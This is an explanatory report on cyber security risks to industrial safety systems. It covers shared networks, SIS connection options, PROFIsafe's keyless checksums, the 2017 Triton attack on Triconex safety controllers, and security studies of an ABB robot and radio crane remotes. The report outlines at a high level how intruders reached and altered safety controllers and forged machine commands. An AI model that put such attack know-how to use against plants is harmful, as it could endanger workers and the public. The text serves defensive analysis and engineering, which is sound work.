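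Investigating a trip can also create new openings, because staff may connect diagnostic equipment, switch a controller to maintenance mode or temporarily expose a computer to the network. Podder and colleagues used planning software to search their simulated plant for routes from a compromised office network to a critical failure. They found none when their model contained only attacks and faults, but found one when they added the plant's safety responses. They then reproduced each step of that route on a test bench. One simulated plant cannot show how common such routes are, but it shows that an analysis that stops at the shutdown can miss them.

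### The parts a safety function shares

Many security dependencies come from equipment that a safety function shares with something else. Ladkin discusses several nuclear plant examples that the British think tank Chatham House collected in 2015.

Networks are the most obvious shared part. A plant may link its shift database to the control system so that employees can log in only while on duty, but the link also gives an intruder in the less protected business network a path to the controls. Other plants have undocumented internet connections. Even a control system isolated from outside networks can be compromised through devices that people carry in. Operators have charged their phones from USB ports in control rooms, and Stuxnet apparently reached an isolated Iranian facility on a USB stick.

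Engineers often connect to their workstations remotely. Dragos describes a common arrangement in which an engineer uses remote desktop to connect from an office computer to an intermediate machine, and from there to the control network. Someone who steals the engineer's credentials can follow the same path. If the safety instrumented system is on the control network, the path may lead to the safety workstation, where the intruder can study and change the trip.

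Even when each channel has its own sensor, the sensors can share a dependency. If technicians adjust all three temperature sensors from one laptop, malware on that laptop could do the same damage as the faulty calibration instrument described earlier.

Remote access makes a plant's safety depend on other companies' security as well. In 1992, a maintenance contractor's infected computer loaded malware into a nuclear plant's control system through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection. Ladkin observes that the care taken to secure the VPN helped the intrusion. A secure connection protects whatever the contractor sends, including malware.

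Malm and colleagues list several defences for remote maintenance of machinery. The two sides can open the connection only at an arranged time, with a person at each end, and the machine's owner can monitor the session and limit its length. The machine should also have local controls that override remote commands, and protection that does not depend on software, so that nobody can bypass it remotely.

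An account is a security weakness when many people know its password or nobody can change it. Ladkin calls unchanged default passwords one of the most common vulnerabilities, and they turn up in critical facilities too. Dragos reported that safety controller projects typically contained two built-in accounts that the user could not control. These accounts were meant to guarantee access in an emergency, but a moderately skilled specialist could find them and use them to get into the controller.

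### Ways of connecting the SIS

Plant owners who want data from the SIS can connect it to the control network in several ways, and the main ones differ in how much convenience the owners give up.

| Connection to the control network | Benefit | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | Shared wiring and support; safety data appears on the ordinary operator displays | An intruder on the control network can attack the SIS directly |
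| Read-only firewall | Operators still get the data, but the firewall blocks commands to safety outputs and access to the programming service | Engineers must go to the safety workstation in person; a flaw in the firewall may reopen the path |
| One-way link | Data can leave the SIS, but nothing can come back over the link | Extra hardware; no commands or acknowledgements from the control side |
| Full separation | No network path from the control system to the SIS | More equipment; the process control system cannot use the safety sensors' readings |

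Dragos labels the shared network "insecure" and notes that many security-conscious owners choose the read-only firewall. The firewall's main inconvenience is modest, because safety programs need changing much less often than ordinary control programs. Being able to edit the reactor's trip from an office would save an engineer a few walks a year, which hardly seems worth the risk.

A one-way link, or data diode, typically consists of an optical fibre with a laser at one end and a reader at the other. Ladkin says this means data physically cannot travel backwards, so the link does not rely on firewall rules. It works well where operators only need to watch the SIS, but less well where they have to reset the trip from the ordinary control system, because the reset command would need a separate path.

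Full separation costs more at the start, but Malm and colleagues point out that it makes later modifications easier because engineers can validate the safety system separately. They think total isolation is often too strict a requirement, since authorised people still need to make changes. Isolation also fails if one of those people connects an infected laptop.

These arrangements protect the trip that should shut the reactor down if it overheats, but none of them stops an intruder from overheating it through the process control system.

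### Checksums and authentication

The SIS also has to exchange messages with its own sensors and valves, often over an ordinary industrial network. Certifying every cable, switch and radio link for safety would be impractical. Designers therefore treat the network as a "black channel" that may lose, delay, repeat or corrupt any message, and leave all the checking to the safety devices at each end.

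PROFIsafe works this way, and by 2016 plants had installed more than 5 million devices that use it. Each message travels inside a standard message of one of PI's two networks, PROFIBUS or PROFINET. The protocol has four main checks:

- A monitoring number lets the receiver detect messages that are missing or out of order.
- A timer puts the equipment in a safe state if no valid new message arrives in time.
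- A codename for each connection reveals messages that have gone to the wrong device.
- A 32-bit checksum, calculated from the content, reveals corrupted data.

The sender and receiver each generate the monitoring number separately and include it in the checksum calculation, without sending it in the message. A message from the wrong point in the sequence therefore fails the check. If a check fails, the receiver replaces the process values with safe ones, usually zeros, and a person normally has to acknowledge the fault before operation resumes.

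This is very effective against accidents. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International puts the probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour, less than 1% of the 10⁻⁷ that SIL 3 allows for the whole safety function.

The figure does not apply to deliberate forgery. Random interference is very unlikely to alter a message and its checksum so that they still match, but the rule for calculating the checksum is in the specification and uses no secret key. Anyone who knows the rule and the connection's settings can therefore produce a matching checksum for false data. The codename does not prevent this, because it is an address and not a secret. PI puts "authentication" in quotation marks when describing the codename.

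Åkerberg's 2009 thesis, *On Security in Safety-Critical Process Control*, explored attacks on PROFINET and PROFIsafe and demonstrated that an attacker could take control of safety-critical devices on the network. Åkerberg found that once an intruder was past the outer defences, process automation had no further countermeasure to protect safety communication from sabotage. PROFIBUS, the older of PI's networks, has a similar weakness. *A Review of PROFIBUS Protocol Vulnerabilities* reports that it lacks authentication, which suggests that a rogue device could join the network and communicate on it.

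PI responded by requiring, in its 2016 description, that PROFIsafe networks be inside security zones, behind gateways with firewalls or VPNs. In its 2015 guideline, PI called it common sense to keep security and functional safety separate in PROFIsafe devices. Every safety function inside a zone therefore depends on that zone's security, so even a correct certificate for the safety protocol can depend on a firewall that somebody else configures.

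The two ends need a secret to prove who sent a message. With a message authentication code, the sender and receiver share a key and use it to calculate a short tag. A forger without the key can only guess the tag. Doebbert and colleagues calculated the odds for a proposed security layer on their radio protocol. With a 4-byte tag and three attempts, a forgery has about a 7 in 10 billion chance of success. With a 2-byte tag, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, above the limit of 1 in 100,000 per minute that they took from a security standard. The tag gives no protection if the key leaks or the intruder controls the device, because the false messages then carry valid tags.

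An authentication code that protects against manipulation can work together with a checksum that protects against random errors. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) describes an emergency stop with both, designed for a related radio protocol.

PROFINET now has a comparable remedy. Niemann, Waldeck and Eßlinger describe three security classes in *PROFINET* (2025). In class 2, the controller and the device prove their identities with digital certificates when they connect, then agree on a key and protect their data with authentication codes. Class 3 also encrypts the process data. PI published the specification for both classes in the summer of 2025, almost sixteen years after Åkerberg's thesis.

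Since PROFIsafe messages travel inside PROFINET messages, class 2 should protect them against forgery on the network. But it does not cover the link between the controller and the engineering tool, which Niemann and colleagues say each manufacturer handles separately. An intruder who changed the reactor's trip from the workstation would therefore not need to forge a PROFINET message. Plants can also mix secure and non-secure devices on one network, and the secure devices do not protect the non-secure ones.

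Adoption of the PROFINET security extensions is at an early stage. In *PROFINET V2.5*, Weber reported in November 2025 that class 1 devices, which have no cryptographic protection for the data, were in use while PI was still testing classes 2 and 3. In February 2026, OT Security Notes' *PROFINET*, a set of university course notes, described adoption as limited.

### When security measures harm safety

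Adding security does not always make a plant safer. Researchers commonly distinguish four relations between safety and security:

- Conditional dependency means that one holds only if the other does. The reactor's trip protects people only as long as nobody can secretly change its program.
- Reinforcement means that a measure for one also helps the other. A lock on the safety workstation stops an intruder, and it also stops a technician who has mistaken it for the ordinary one.
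- Conflict means that a measure for one makes the other worse.
- Independence means that neither affects the other.

Security weaknesses may be independent of safety less often than they seem. Malm and colleagues consider data confidentiality irrelevant to safety integrity, and a competitor who copies the reactor's recipe does not weaken its safety trip. But if Dragos is right that attackers need detailed knowledge of a plant to damage it, stolen design documents could later help someone cause that damage.

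Conflict between safety and security needs the most attention, because a security measure can disable a safety function even when nobody is attacking. Suppose the reactor is heating up and an operator types the wrong password three times. If the system then locks the account, as its security designers intended, the operator can no longer cut the feed from the screen. Built-in emergency accounts prevent this, but an intruder can use them too. A better solution is to let anyone in the control room stop the reactor with a hard-wired button, and to require a login only for restarting it or changing its settings. Somebody could misuse the button to interrupt production, but not to remove the protection.

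Devices can also lock each other out. In the protocol that Doebbert and colleagues studied, a receiver that gets no valid message in three attempts rejects the sender until someone reconfigures the connection. This makes forgery harder, but ordinary radio interference can also trigger the lockout and cause one of the nuisance trips that lead to bypasses. The researchers calculated that allowing ten attempts would still keep the chance of a forgery below 7 in a billion. The protocol could therefore tolerate more interference with little loss of security.

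Delay is a more physical problem. A light curtain stops a press when a hand breaks its beam, and designers assume that the hand moves at up to 2 metres per second. The curtain must therefore be at least this far from the press:

minimum distance = 2 m/s × response time

If encryption added 10 milliseconds to the response time, the curtain would have to move back by 2 centimetres. Adding encryption to an existing machine without moving the curtain would make the machine more dangerous. The same delay would hardly matter for the reactor, whose temperature might take minutes to rise, unless the delay caused safety messages to miss their time limit.

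Encryption can also undermine the error rate assumed in a checksum's design. PROFIsafe's error detection is approved for channels in which up to 1% of the bits are wrong. With some kinds of encryption, one damaged bit becomes many when the receiver decrypts the message, so the decrypted message may contain far more errors than the checksum's designers assumed. The wireless emergency stop's protocol, by contrast, allows for an error rate of up to 50%, at which the received bits are no better than random.

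Even a security patch can interfere with a safety function that worked before. Malm and colleagues recommend separate risk assessments for safety and security, but they also want engineers to validate some security measures within the safety process, because these might block a safety function. For the reactor, engineers would trigger the trip with encryption on, the network busy and the login server down, and check that the feed valve still closes in time.

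## The 2017 Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers

In 2017, intruders loaded malware onto the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, with no explosion or injury. The malware, which analysts call Triton, Trisis or HatMan, was the first publicly known to target a safety instrumented system (SIS). The controllers belonged to a product line certified for use up to SIL 3.

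### Two shutdowns in one summer

US officials have not named the plant. According to Hart Energy, the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, and earlier reports had identified it as the Petro Rabigh refinery complex on the Red Sea coast.

The security firm Mandiant found that the intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the SIS, as cited in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022). They moved through the office and plant networks to the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a notice to industry.

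According to Dark Reading's summary of a later US indictment, the attackers then learned that the controllers accepted new code only when someone had turned a physical key to "program", and that some were already in that position. They installed an early version of Triton on one of these, which served sulfur recovery and burner management equipment. Within minutes, the safety system started an emergency shutdown of the refinery.

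According to the FBI, the attackers first used Triton in June. The specialists who supported the plant's safety system did not recognise the failure as an attack, and according to Jeffries and colleagues the company called in security experts only after repeated failures. Meanwhile, the attackers installed software to steal logins on the plant's historian server. They used Triton again in August, and the plant shut down a second time. This time investigators found the malware. MITRE's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, puts the resulting stoppage at more than a week. The attackers then broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

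The June shutdown protected the plant that day but did not remove the intruders. If staff had treated the unexplained trip as a possible attack, they might have found the malware about two months earlier.

### The attribution to a Russian institute

Analysts suspected from the start that a state was behind the attack, because the malware was expensive to develop and offered no obvious way to make money. In 2018, Mandiant concluded with high confidence that a Russian research institute had developed the malware. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020.

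The Department of Justice made the most detailed accusation in March 2022, in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. Prosecutors charged a programmer at the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM), which is affiliated with the Russian Ministry of Defence. They allege that between February and July 2018 the group also studied similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them.

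The FBI states as fact that TsNIIKhM was responsible for the attack. The Department of Justice notes that an indictment is only an allegation, so the indicted programmer's role remains unproven.

### What TÜV Rheinland certified

The attackers wrote Triton for one model of processor module, the 3008, in the Tricon, a controller in the Triconex product line. Invensys owned Triconex when the certificate described below was issued, and Schneider Electric owned it by the time of the attack. *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, lists the affected firmware versions as 10.0 to 10.4.

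In October 2006, TÜV Rheinland (2006) certified Tricon version 10.2.1 as suitable for safety functions up to SIL 3. The certificate lists the standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, and the uses it covers include emergency shutdown. Version 10.2.1 is within the range of affected versions, although the plant may have been running a neighbouring version.

The assessors examined two new input and output modules and relied on earlier reports for the rest of the system. They visited the manufacturer in California, reviewed its development process and documents, and watched tests in which engineers deliberately inserted faults. In every case, the system either detected the fault or went to its safe state. None of the tests they list involved an attacker. The assessors also checked the reliability calculation, which assumed that 1% of failures had a common cause, compared with 5% in the reactor example.

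TÜV Rheinland's approval addressed the standard's requirements for the design of the controller. TÜV left the requirements for planning, operation, maintenance and modification to the end user, who could consult three manuals that contain all the conditions for safe use.

According to ICS-CERT, two of those manuals, the planning guide and the developer's guide, have a section on security. The manufacturer's instructions there include:

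- keeping the safety system on an isolated network;
- locking the controllers in cabinets and never leaving them in "program";
- connecting engineering workstations to no network other than the safety network;
- showing operators an alarm whenever a key is in "program".

ICS-CERT was describing the manuals as they were after the attack, and the 2006 editions may have been less explicit. But if the plant's copies contained these instructions, the plant was running its controllers outside the conditions their SIL 3 rating depended on. The controllers would have kept working normally, so nothing in daily operation would have made this obvious.

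The manufacturer, Invensys, gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a fuller account of security in *Tricon V10 Conformance to Regulatory Guide 1.152* (2010). The document uses "security", as the regulator does, to mean protection against "a predictable set of nonmalicious acts", such as an operator's slip. Protection against malicious attacks fell to each nuclear plant's own security programme. One appendix summarises outside tests of the controller, including its response to a flood of network traffic. Another discusses potential vulnerabilities that the design does not mitigate and suggests a remedy for each.

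The NRC's *Summary Table of Proposed Changes to Triconex Topical Report Draft SE* records that the regulator, in its draft, told plants not to connect the workstation while the controller was performing its safety role. The manufacturer objected that its own report contained no such restriction.

### What the attackers could do

*MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a report by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the fullest technical account of the attack. The attackers first needed a computer on the safety network. From there, their software imitated the manufacturer's programming tool and sent the controller a program. That program used a flaw in the firmware to gain full privileges, then added hidden code to the copy of the firmware running in memory.

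From then on, the attackers could use any device on the safety network to run any code on the controller and to read and change its memory, even while it was in full operation. The hidden code was stored only in memory, so a full reset would remove it.

The Tricon's three processors vote on every output, and the system takes one out of service if its result differs from the other two. As with the reactor's trip, the vote would not detect altered instructions if all three processors had the same ones, because their results would still match.

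### The conditions that made the attack possible

The attackers first had to reach the plant's safety network. ICS-CERT states that the malware needs unrestricted access to that network, either remotely or in person. Jeffries and colleagues conclude that the plant had not properly separated it from its other networks. MITRE reports that the attackers used valid logins and remote desktop connections, and passed through poorly configured firewalls. If the safety network had been properly isolated, they would have needed someone to carry the malware in, for example on a laptop.

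The key switch could also have stopped the attackers. Dragos reported that the controller was in "program" during operation, and that arbitrary changes to its logic would not have been possible in "run". Plants can rarely follow the instruction to keep the key in "run" all the time, though. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the US government's first analysis, notes that a changing process may require fairly frequent reprogramming. The switch also protects only against the installation of the malware. CISA found that the hidden code, once in place, responded to commands whatever the position of the key, so turning the key back to "run" after maintenance would not have stopped malware installed earlier that day.

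Built-in accounts were a weakness of the equipment, but there is no good evidence that they contributed to this incident. Dragos described them as typical of safety controllers and reported that newer Triconex models no longer had them, which implies that older ones did. But Dragos did not report that the attackers used them, and neither CISA nor ICS-CERT includes them in its explanation of the attack.

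The controller's own weaknesses also contributed. Its programming link required no authentication. An owner could restrict which network addresses were allowed to connect, but CISA did not consider this effective because an attacker could work from the authorised workstation. Even without the firmware flaw, an intruder on the safety network could have loaded a different safety program onto a controller whose key was set to "program". The flaw also allowed the attackers to keep control after somebody turned the key back.

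### From "no inherent vulnerability" to two vulnerabilities

On 13 December 2017, Dragos wrote that the malware "leverages no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric products" and attributed the attackers' success to their understanding of how the controllers worked. However, ICS-CERT's 2018 advisory lists two vulnerabilities in the model 3008, with severity scores of 9.0 and 7.9 out of 10, and states that the malware specifically targets them.

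The difference comes mainly from the evidence available. Triton's core function used four program files, and Dragos had only two of them. It acknowledged that it could not determine the effect on the plant without the others. Five days later, ICS-CERT had analysed the missing part but was still researching what some of its steps did to the controller. Government analysts and Schneider Electric then investigated together and found the flaws. The government updated its malware report in April 2018, and Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Updates HatMan Attack Report* (2018) described the new version as closer to a complete rewrite.

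Dragos may also have been using "vulnerability" in a narrow sense. Its report mentions insecure authentication and the built-in accounts, which many people would call vulnerabilities even though the manufacturers designed the products that way. But Dragos stated flatly that the malware used no exploit, and two of the four files were not enough to support that claim.

The flaw also shows that a safety certificate is weak evidence of resistance to attack. CISA called it "previously-unknown", so the manufacturer's 2010 list of potential vulnerabilities presumably did not include it. TÜV Rheinland's fault tests were unlikely to find it either, because the firmware behaved incorrectly only when someone supplied carefully chosen data.

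### Did the certified design work?

Defenders of the certificate can cite the plant's shutdown. According to the FBI, several controllers detected an anomaly and the plant automatically entered a safe state. TÜV Rheinland's assessors had looked for this behaviour when engineers inserted faults. A less careful design might have kept running with damaged software and an unreliable trip, possibly without the staff knowing.

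But the anomaly came from bugs in the malware. The controllers detected a fault in their software, not the break-in itself. CISA's analysts later tested a version of the hidden code with its known bugs corrected, and confirmed that an attacker could use it to run arbitrary code on a Tricon. They do not describe testing a complete attack on a working plant, so other checks might have caught one. Even so, the 2017 shutdowns are not evidence that the controller would have stopped a version of the malware without those bugs.

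These two readings are compatible. The design handled a fault correctly, and the fault existed only because the attackers had made mistakes. The incident is a modest success for the certificate, which supports a claim about faults, but it should not be counted as a success against attackers.

Schneider Electric advertises more than one billion hours of Tricon operation with "no failure on demand". The attack does not contradict this claim, because the malware caused the shutdowns and nothing in the process had required one. But it is not evidence for the claim, since the record would still show no failure on demand if the attackers had disabled a trip and left before the plant needed it.

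There is good evidence for a third interpretation, that the plant was to blame. Somebody had left a key switch in the "program" position, and the safety network could be reached from outside it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) thought that following the manufacturer's guidance "should sufficiently mitigate this risk". Jeffries and colleagues blame poor security practices for the attackers' ability to program the SIS.

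However, this reading became less convincing once the firmware flaws were known. Operators could not have corrected those flaws, and they did not choose a programming link without authentication. ICS-CERT also warned in December 2017 that none of the available precautions was a complete solution. The plant's practices let the attackers reach the controller and load their first program, which was enough to give them lasting control because of the product's weaknesses.

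The certificate makes the end user responsible for operation, which makes it easy to blame the operator. This division is reasonable for things the manufacturer cannot control, such as how often a valve is tested. It is less reasonable when the product's only strong barrier against reprogramming is a key that staff must sometimes turn.

### Failing safe and altered logic

Dragos said that a breached SIS is not dangerous as long as it fails safe. Similarly, ICS-CERT wrote in its first report that a safety system does not directly control the process, so degrading it will not make a healthy process malfunction.

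Both statements are true, and hacking a safety controller does not by itself cause an explosion. But the argument about failing safe only applies when the controller fails. Suppose the reactor's trip closes the feed at 150 °C, and an intruder changes the limit to 250 °C. The sensors read correctly, the three processors agree and the valve works. No part has failed, so the controller does not go to its safe state, and it leaves the feed open when the temperature reaches 150 °C.

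Dragos recognised this possibility in the same report, which mentions that attackers could change the set points at which the safety system takes over, and that this could leave the plant unprotected when it needed the system. So the reassurance holds for crude interference, like that of 2017, but not for altered logic that runs without errors. The Department of Justice alleges that the attackers intended the latter, and designed Triton to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing to work normally.

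Even then, an accident would happen only if the process reached a dangerous condition and other protections also failed. Jeffries and colleagues recommend pressure relief valves and dikes to contain hazardous material, and suggest that safety systems can use relay-based logic, which is less exposed to cyberattack.

### What the attackers wanted

The attackers' aim can only be inferred, because the plant shut down before they could finish. Dragos had no evidence that anyone had compromised the plant's safety when it was needed. CISA found that the recovered program installed the hidden code but never used it, and thought a separate program probably existed to do so.

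CISA considered Triton valuable for reconnaissance, but likely to be one part of a larger attack that would have damaged the industrial process "or worse". The agency also thought that someone had very likely developed malware for the ordinary control system. No such malware had become known by 2019, and without it nobody can say what accident, if any, the attackers intended.

The malware's design gives some support to the view that the attackers intended to cause physical damage. An attacker who wanted only to stop production would not have needed hidden code that kept the controller running. But an attacker preparing for a possible later attack would want the same access, and might never intend to use it in peacetime. The Department of Justice describes techniques "designed to enable future physical damage", which fits either possibility.

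In December 2017, Dragos wrote that the attack could lead to loss of life, "BUT, not easily nor likely directly", and warned against hype. The evidence supports the claim that the attackers built a tool that could have helped to kill people, but it is less certain that they intended to kill anyone.

### What newer controllers changed

Schneider Electric addressed the vulnerability in version 11.3 of the Tricon, released in June 2018, and added further protections in version 11.4. Dragos had reported in 2017 that newer models removed the built-in accounts and required the controller and the workstation to authenticate each other with digital certificates.

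These changes make a repeat of the 2017 attack harder, but they also make the controller's security depend more on the engineering workstation. CISA noted that the certificates are stored there, so an attacker who controls the workstation could use them to sign a malicious program. It called the measure "at best" a stop-gap and recommended several layers of defence to keep intruders from reaching the controller.

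The newer Tricon CX also has a security certificate. ISASecure, a certification scheme based on IEC 62443, lists version 12 as meeting Capability Security Level 1 if the user follows the manufacturer's security guide. Unlike the 2006 certificate, this one covers the controller's security features. But level 1 is meant for protection against casual or accidental violations, and defending against a group that spent a year inside a company and wrote its own firmware malware would require something much closer to level 4.

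A buyer worried about another Triton cannot rely on the security certificate alone, although the controller may be stronger than its certified level and might withstand such a group. Many owners also still have the older equipment. Almost four years after the corrected version came out, the FBI warned that older Tricons remained in use and were vulnerable to a similar attack.

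## Machines certified one at a time and then connected

The Triton attackers targeted a single controller. The connection between two machines can also be a weak point, even when each machine has passed its own assessment.

Suppose a robot loads metal sheets into a press. Both machines have an emergency stop, and assessors have confirmed that each button stops its own machine. A sheet jams, and a worker hits the stop on the press and reaches in. The press stops, but the robot swings round with the next sheet and injures the worker, even though both machines worked as certified.

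Robot engineers know this problem, and the second part of ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots, has separate clauses on how much equipment each emergency stop must cover and on neighbouring robot cells (ISO, 2025). The obvious remedy is to link the machines so that the button on the press also stops the robot. But if the link runs through the press's controller and a network, stopping the robot this way depends on the security of both. Someone who can alter the controller can keep the stop signal from reaching the robot. The press's assessor had no reason to look for this, because the press itself still stops, and the robot's assessor did not know there would be a press.

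The standards do not require engineers to assess machines one at a time. IEC (2026) describes IEC 62061 as covering groups of machines that work together in a coordinated way. Its 2021 edition added a reference to security requirements but left specific measures to another document. In practice, according to Hänninen and colleagues, companies typically analyse and certify each vehicle or piece of equipment in isolation, without considering security threats. This lets a manufacturer sell the same machine to many sites based on one assessment, but the assessor sees the machine before anyone has decided what to connect it to.

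### The system definition

A hazard analysis under IEC 62061 starts from a system definition, which describes the product's intended function, environment and interfaces. This definition limits which hazards the analyst can find. If it describes a robot with a power supply, a gripper and a trained operator, the analyst will consider a power failure, a dropped part or a wrong button press, but not what a visiting technician could do through the maintenance port, because the definition includes neither.

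Hänninen and colleagues propose extending the definition to cover intentional misuse and sabotage, and they list what to consider. The list includes the company's own staff, subcontractors, competitors, hackers, criminals, terrorists, litigants and the press, as well as fires, storms, floods and transport accidents. Its longest part covers interfaces and equipment: sensors, internal data connections, ports for configuration, diagnostics, testing and upgrades, mobile phone links, USB devices, printers, control centres and cloud services. The purpose is to find every point where someone could tamper with the system during development, production, operation or maintenance.

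The researchers say that the list is only guidance and is not complete. Even so, its ten kinds of people and about twenty kinds of interface make some 200 pairs, before anyone considers two weaknesses together. An analyst needs some way to decide which pairs matter.

Safety engineers also can't write such a definition alone, because they seldom know everything a modern machine connects to. Hänninen and colleagues want a company's teams to write it together.

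### The mine study

The researchers tried their approach on a system for moving material in an underground mine. Its vehicles would cooperate, and people could drive some of them from the cab or remotely, from a control room above ground, over wired and wireless networks. Remote driving improves safety because the vehicles can start work after blasting, while dust and gases still make the tunnels too dangerous for people to enter.

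It also makes a vehicle's safety depend on the network. Unlike a driver in the cab, a remote driver needs the network to see the tunnel and apply the brake, so anyone standing near the vehicle depends on it too.

The team first did a preliminary hazard analysis according to IEC 62061. They then extended the system definition to include the additional people and interfaces and repeated the analysis with security threats included. They report finding new hazards "quite easily", as well as more ways for the system to enter a hazardous state. The original analysis had missed these because their causes did not count as failures.

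Next, the team classified the new hazards using the scheme in IEC 62061, which considers how severe the harm would be, how often the hazard is expected to occur, how likely it is, and whether people could avoid it. Each security-related hazard received a SIL, like any other hazard. This kept the work within the safety standard and put all the hazards on one scale, so the team could rank them and choose countermeasures from both fields. The researchers add that companies may need to reassess hazard lists from earlier projects, even if the product's function and setting are unchanged, because the scope of the definition has changed.

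The ranking helps engineers decide what to fix first, but it rests partly on a guess, because the scheme requires an expected frequency for sabotage as well as for faults. Hänninen and colleagues also acknowledge that when a countermeasure comes from a security standard, somebody has to translate the required rigour from one standard to the other. Braband's objections to converting between the scales apply here.

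The result is believable, but the evidence for it is limited. The study covered one system, which was still in development, and the paper does not list or count the new hazards, so readers cannot tell how many there were or whether any would have been serious. The researchers were testing their own method, and they do not report that an independent team repeated the analysis. Checking any system a second time with a longer checklist will also probably turn up something new.

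Part of the finding also follows from the definitions, because an analysis that counts only failures and foreseeable misuse as causes cannot find a hazard caused by sabotage. The team also made two changes at once by considering attackers and analyzing the vehicles as a connected group. The paper concludes that interconnected systems lead to additional hazards when security is considered, but it does not report an extended analysis of a single vehicle for comparison, which might have found some of the same hazards.

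So the study is good evidence that the way analysts define a system limits what they find, but it is weak evidence of how much danger they miss when they use the usual definitions. Experiments on real equipment help show how much they miss.

### A robot in a cage

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) reports tests on a common type of factory robot, a six-joint ABB arm that could carry 6 kg. The tests also covered its controller and its teach pendant, the hand-held unit people use to operate and program the robot. The robot stood in a cage and had the manufacturer's standard safety measures. The whole installation cost about $75,000.

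The researchers gained complete control of the robot's controller over the network. They then tried to make the robot move inaccurately, operate unsafely and damage itself, though the strength of their evidence varied across the three.

The researchers measured the loss of accuracy directly. With altered settings, an arm programmed to move in a straight line strayed from its normal path by just under 2 mm, which can be enough to ruin the workpiece, depending on the job. This deviation would not hurt anyone near the robot, but the researchers point out that a slightly wrong weld could weaken a car body and endanger people outside the factory.

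For the safety test, they made the teach pendant show that the motors were off and the robot was in manual mode, when the motors were actually on and the robot was in automatic mode. A worker who trusted the display might walk up to the arm and be injured if it moved, though this is an inference, because the test demonstrated only the false display.

The researchers also inferred the damage to the robot. They prepared settings intended to drive the joints beyond their physical limits but did not run them, because they could not risk breaking the equipment. They showed the settings to a technician who normally operated the robot, and he or she confirmed that the effect would be destructive. They also examined the controller's software and found only checks that an intruder could bypass.

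The robot's safeguards depended on the controller's software to different degrees:

- The emergency stop would still have acted. Its button was wired to a safety board made mostly of fixed circuits and relays, which users cannot reprogram.
- The cage would still have kept people away from the arm, as long as they stayed outside. The false display is dangerous because it gives them a reason to go in. If the gate has a switch wired to the safety board, opening it should stop the arm whatever the display shows.
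- The speed limit would probably not have helped. Robots move slowly in manual mode so that a programmer can stand nearby, but this robot was really in automatic mode. Quarta and colleagues also count speed limits among the settings that an intruder might change.

The emergency stop is also limited, because somebody has to press it. The researchers doubt that a worker misled by the display would react in time to a quick, unexpected movement.

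This protects people fairly well from injury by a caged robot. They are less protected from robots designed to work beside them without a fence. ABB's YuMi, one such robot, switched between manual and automatic mode in software instead of with a physical key. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but they inferred from its software that an intruder might be able to change the mode without the operator's involvement. They also report that some manufacturers implement the emergency stop in software or put it on a wireless pendant. As safeguards move from wiring into software, more of them depend on the controller's security.

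ABB patched or mitigated all the vulnerabilities described in the study. One was the weak protection of stored passwords, which ABB said was by design because the user accounts were there more for safety than for security. They gave people different roles and kept them from making mistakes. That is a sensible purpose, but a buyer who sees a login screen will probably also expect it to keep intruders out.

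The study covered one model from one manufacturer. The researchers argue that industrial robots have similar architectures but note that other makes may not have the same flaws. They also surveyed 50 robot specialists, and 20 replied, mostly academics. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but 60% of those who answered had customised the robots' safety measures, and 76% had never had a professional security assessment. Customised safeguards may differ from those the manufacturer assessed.

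A follow-up paper, *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, extends the analysis from a single robot to the factory network. It describes equipment whose designers assumed that the network and the other components could be trusted. That assumption is reasonable for a standalone robot, but it becomes false once the factory connects the robot to something an intruder can reach, even if the robot itself hasn't changed.

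### Radio remote controls

Radio remote controls are an even simpler kind of connection. An operator presses a button on a hand-held transmitter, and a receiver on the crane, hoist or other machine closes a relay that starts a motor. In the security company Trend Micro's study *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) reviewed documents from 17 manufacturers and inspected products from seven. They also found more than a dozen construction sites using such remotes within a 10 km radius, and eight of the sites let them run tests.

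The researchers operated machines without the legitimate remote. In the most worrying case, described in Trend Micro's *Attacks Against Industrial Machines via Vulnerable Radio Remote Controllers*, they switched a machine on after its operator had issued an emergency stop. They demonstrated control of the machine, but that this could injure someone is again an inference. Trend Micro sells security products and has an interest in such findings, but the restart does not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk.

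The remotes had several protective features, all designed to prevent accidents.

| Feature | Accident it prevents | Why it may not stop an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing code shared by transmitter and receiver | A remote moves the wrong machine | Anyone who knows the code can imitate the remote |
| Passcode on the transmitter | An unauthorised person uses the remote | Anyone who learns the passcode can use it |
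| Operator's identity tag | A beginner attempts a difficult operation | People can steal or copy the tag |
| Infrared link that limits the working area | Someone operates the machine from too far away | An attacker who knows the protocol can imitate the link |

Andersson and colleagues expected the stop command to have special treatment, such as greater resistance to transmission errors, but found no evidence of this in the devices they analysed.

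The emergency stop on the remote is not a dependable safeguard against an attacker for these machines, because even if it stops the machine, the attacker may be able to restart it. A hardwired switch that cuts the machine's power would still work if someone could reach it, as would a physical barrier that keeps people out from under the load. A speed limit built into the motor or its drive should also hold, since the remote only operates relays, but a crane can crush a person even at its normal speed.

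One of the cranes in the study shows how a system definition can go out of date. A factory installed it in 1997 with a control unit on a cable, replaced that with a radio remote in 2012 and had not changed it since. Anyone who wanted to move the load originally had to hold the control unit, but after 2012 they only needed to be within radio range. An analysis from 1997 could have been correct when it was written and still have left out people who could later move the load by radio.

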